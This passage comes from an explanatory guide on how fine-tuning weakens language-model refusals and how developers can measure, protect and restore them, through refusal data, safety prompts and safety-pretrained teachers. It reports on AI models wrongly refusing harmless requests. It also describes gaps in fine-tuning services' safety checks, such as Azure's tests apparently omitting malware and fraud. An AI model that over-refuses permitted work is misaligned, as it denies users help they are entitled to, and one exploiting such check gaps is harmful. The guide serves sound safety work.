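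They also wrote pairs of similar prompts on the same political topic, one the model should refuse and one it should answer. Adding such pairs to the training data reduced wrongful refusals on new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. This supports Bianchi and colleagues' suspicion that over-refusal comes from a lack of harmless examples with alarming words. However, the datasets in this comparison weren't perfectly matched. Training on the harmless examples also used a KL divergence from the starting model instead of the plain loss. A developer who adds the same pairs to ordinary SFT may therefore see a smaller benefit.

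A developer can use the starting model to write the refusals too, by giving it harmful requests with an added instruction to refuse. If the model answers some requests anyway, the developer can retry them with stronger instructions instead of dropping them. In López-Ávila and colleagues' data, dropping them would have removed almost 20% of the prompts, probably including many that the model most needed to learn to refuse. Retrying left only 0.2% without a usable refusal.

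### Retraining after the damage

A developer can restore lost refusals after training with very little data. Guo and colleagues took Llama and Qwen models that had lost refusals through training on Alpaca and trained them on refusal examples. Ten refusal examples returned the harmful-compliance rate on HEx-PHI to 0% in models that had been trained on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did so in models that had been trained on 5,000. With five epochs, batches of eight and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the repair took about 10 updates in the first case and 35 in the second.

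The repair's effect on general ability depended on how the model had been trained. For models trained on 5,000 examples with LoRA, no score on MMLU, BoolQ or ARC-Easy fell by more than 0.7 points. Among the fully fine-tuned models, the BoolQ score fell by 10.6 points for one Llama copy and by 13.0 for one Qwen copy, though most other scores changed little or rose. The repair didn't undo earlier damage to ability. The fully fine-tuned Llama copies still scored only 28% to 33% on MMLU, little better than guessing.

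These detailed results all come from copies that had received extra refusal training before the Alpaca run. Ten examples might be enough to restore refusals in those copies but not in an ordinary chat model.

Guo and colleagues don't report a test of over-refusal. This matters more here than in mixing, because the repair data contains no helpful answers to balance the refusals. The ability scores might not reveal a model that refuses everything, since these tests normally compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and don't require it to write a response.

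The toy model with two weights shows how such a repair could cause over-refusal. Suppose harmless training has raised b to 5, so that the model refuses 0.7% of harmless prompts and answers half of the harmful ones. Training on refusals alone lowers b and raises the harm weight c by the same amount. By the time the model answers only 0.5% of harmful prompts, b has fallen to about 2.35, and the model refuses 8.7% of harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts with answers to the repair data would raise b again.

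### Changing the prompt after training

Developers normally use the same prompt format in training and in the finished product, because a model performs best on inputs like those it trained on. Lyu and colleagues recommend one exception, which is to train without a safety prompt (a system prompt that tells the model to be safe) and add one when people use the model.

The main test used Llama-2-7b-Chat, GSM8K and the safety prompt that Meta recommended for Llama 2. The table shows the harmful-compliance rate on DirectHarm4, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

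| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained | No | 20.3% | 2.75% |
| Not trained | Yes | 6.5% | 0% |
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Training with the safety prompt and keeping it in use gave the highest rate of harmful compliance. Adding the prompt only after training gave the lowest rate among the trained models, but reduced accuracy by about 3.5 points. A different safety prompt, which puts reminders both before and after the user's message, did even better, with a rate of 0.17% and an accuracy of 31.3%. Stopping training early didn't achieve the same balance, because accuracy and harmful compliance generally rose together when the prompt format was the same during and after training.

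Training on one prompt mostly affects similar prompts, so using a different prompt format in training than in deployment can protect refusals. Ren and Sutherland represent this influence with a term K, which is probably larger between prompts that share a template. If every training example includes the safety prompt followed by a direct answer, the model learns to answer directly after that prompt. Leaving the safety prompt out of training makes the model more likely to keep associating it with refusing.

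The results support this explanation only in part. Removing the safety prompt after training with it also reduced harmful compliance, as the explanation predicts. But when Lyu and colleagues trained with the plain chat format and tested with the Alpaca format, which has no safety instruction, the harmful compliance rate was 20.5%, compared with 11.0% when they kept the plain format. Training with one safety prompt and testing with another still noticeably reduced refusals. The new prompt's content therefore matters as well as its novelty. Lyu and colleagues describe their understanding of the method as "quite limited".

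The method also worked on other data and another model. After single runs on OpenOrca, a general instruction set, the Llama model's rate was 36.3% without the safety prompt, 21.5% with it in both training and use, and 2.5% with it only in use. Its scores on science questions were about the same without the prompt as with it only in use. For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on GSM8K, adding the prompt after training lowered the rate from 22.8% to 4.5% and changed accuracy by 0.3 points. The rate was still higher than the 0.75% that GPT-3.5 Turbo had with the safety prompt before training.

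A safety prompt, too, is likely to cause over-refusal, which these experiments don't measure. In the original XSTest study, Llama 2's system prompt more than doubled its full refusals of safe prompts. A developer who adds a safety prompt should expect some over-refusal and may prefer a milder wording. The protection also depends on the developer controlling the prompt, so it's much weaker if customers can replace the system prompt or download the model's weights.

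### Starting from a model that learned to refuse earlier

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety data in pretraining makes refusals last longer. It used SafeLM-1.7B, a model from an earlier project that rewrote risky web documents before training on them. That project turned moderately unsafe pages into safer text with more context, and the worst pages into refusal dialogues and educational articles.

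Shang and colleagues compared SafeLM with SmolLM2-1.7B, its counterpart with ordinary pretraining. Both models received the same safety training and then trained on GSM8K for one epoch. Shang and colleagues also used SafeLM as a teacher for models with ordinary pretraining. The student model writes responses to SafeLM's safety data, and training moves its prediction for each token closer to the teacher's. The student also trains on ordinary instructions with the plain loss to keep its abilities.

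The table gives the average harmful-compliance rate on four lists of requests and the average score on four ability tests taken before the GSM8K training.

| Model | Before GSM8K | After GSM8K | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, taught by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, taught by SafeLM | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1 |
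| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, taught by SafeLM | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5 |

SafeLM kept almost all its refusals, but it is a very weak model, scoring 26.6% on MMLU, which is close to guessing, and 5.3% on GSM8K. Its harmful-compliance rate may be low partly because it can't write a usable harmful answer. The SmolLM2 student is better evidence because it was as capable as the ordinary SmolLM2 model and still lost far fewer refusals.

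When the student trained on SafeLM's responses instead of its own, its rate after GSM8K was 15.5%, slightly worse than with no teacher. This agrees with the earlier evidence that on-policy training causes less forgetting.

Few developers could use this method themselves, since it needs a safety-pretrained teacher and that teacher's safety data. Companies that release models could use it, and a developer could then choose a starting model by how well it keeps refusing harmful requests after a standard fine-tuning run. Shang and colleagues tested only one teacher, and none of their eight benchmarks measures over-refusal, so a student may also have become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

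### What do fine-tuning services check?

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can inspect the training data, test the finished model, or do both. Inspecting the data can't prevent the loss of refusals described here, because harmless data should pass inspection, so the company can detect the loss only by testing the finished model.

Microsoft's March 2025 documentation for Azure describes both checks. If the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and Azure shows the customer which categories caused the failure. After training, Azure tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. The sample error message lists hate, self-harm and violence, but not malware or fraud, two of the categories where refusals weakened most in the 2023 study. A model could therefore pass a test focused on the listed categories even if it now refuses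 fewer requests involving malware or fraud. The documentation is more than a year old, so customers should check the current rules.

OpenAI had announced moderation of training data by 2023, according to Qi and colleagues. In 2025, customers on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the service had rejected files as unsafe and, in one case, that a job had failed because of unsafe outputs. These complaints suggest that OpenAI was checking both the data and the model, but they are too few to show what the checks covered or how strict they were.

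OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. A customer who then moves to another model will need to repeat the safety tests, because the replacement may respond differently to the same data.

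By May 2026, Fireworks AI was also describing its managed SFT jobs in the past tense and directing customers to an API for running training from their own code. The managed jobs had tested each model on examples held out from the customer's data, which measures performance on the task but not refusals. According to the software company Tessl, Google still offered managed fine-tuning for Gemini through Vertex AI after OpenAI's announcement, and Amazon offered it for Claude through Bedrock. Tessl's report is second-hand and doesn't cover what either service checks.

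Developers can still fine-tune open-weight models on their own machines, where no outside company checks the result.

### Testing before and after training

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide advises customers to set up their tests before they train, and to hold out part of the dataset for comparison. The same advice works for refusals, but the held-out data will usually contain no harmful requests, so the developer has to add them. A basic test takes six steps:

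1. Fix the system prompt, chat template and sampling settings that the product will use. Run the starting model and the fine-tuned model with exactly these settings. If users can change the system prompt, test without it as well.
2. Measure refusal on at least two lists of harmful requests, and include some written in the style of the task. One of Lyu and colleagues' Llama models had a harmful-compliance rate of 0.26% on AdvBench and 11.0% on DirectHarm4, so a single list can miss most of the problem.
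3. Measure over-refusal on the safe prompts in XSTest and on harmless requests from the product's own subject that contain alarming words. A medical assistant, for example, needs questions about overdoses and poisons that it should answer.
4. Measure capability on held-out task examples and on a few general tests. At least one should require written answers, so that a model that refuses or replies with a single letter gets a low score.
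5. Use the same judge for both models and read a sample of the responses, especially those whose result changed. Compare categories as well as averages.
6. Decide beforehand how large a change is acceptable. A model that fulfils none of 330 harmful requests could still have a true rate of about 0.9% on similar requests, so a high-risk product needs a longer list.

If a fine-tuned model no longer refuses harmful requests, the developer can first test checkpoints from earlier in training, since refusals and task accuracy don't always change at the same time. OpenAI's service, for instance, keeps the checkpoints from the last three epochs. After adding refusals to the training data, retraining or editing the system prompt, the developer should repeat all the measurements and include some requests that weren't used to choose the fix. Otherwise, a fix that made the model refuse harmless requests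 could look like a complete success.
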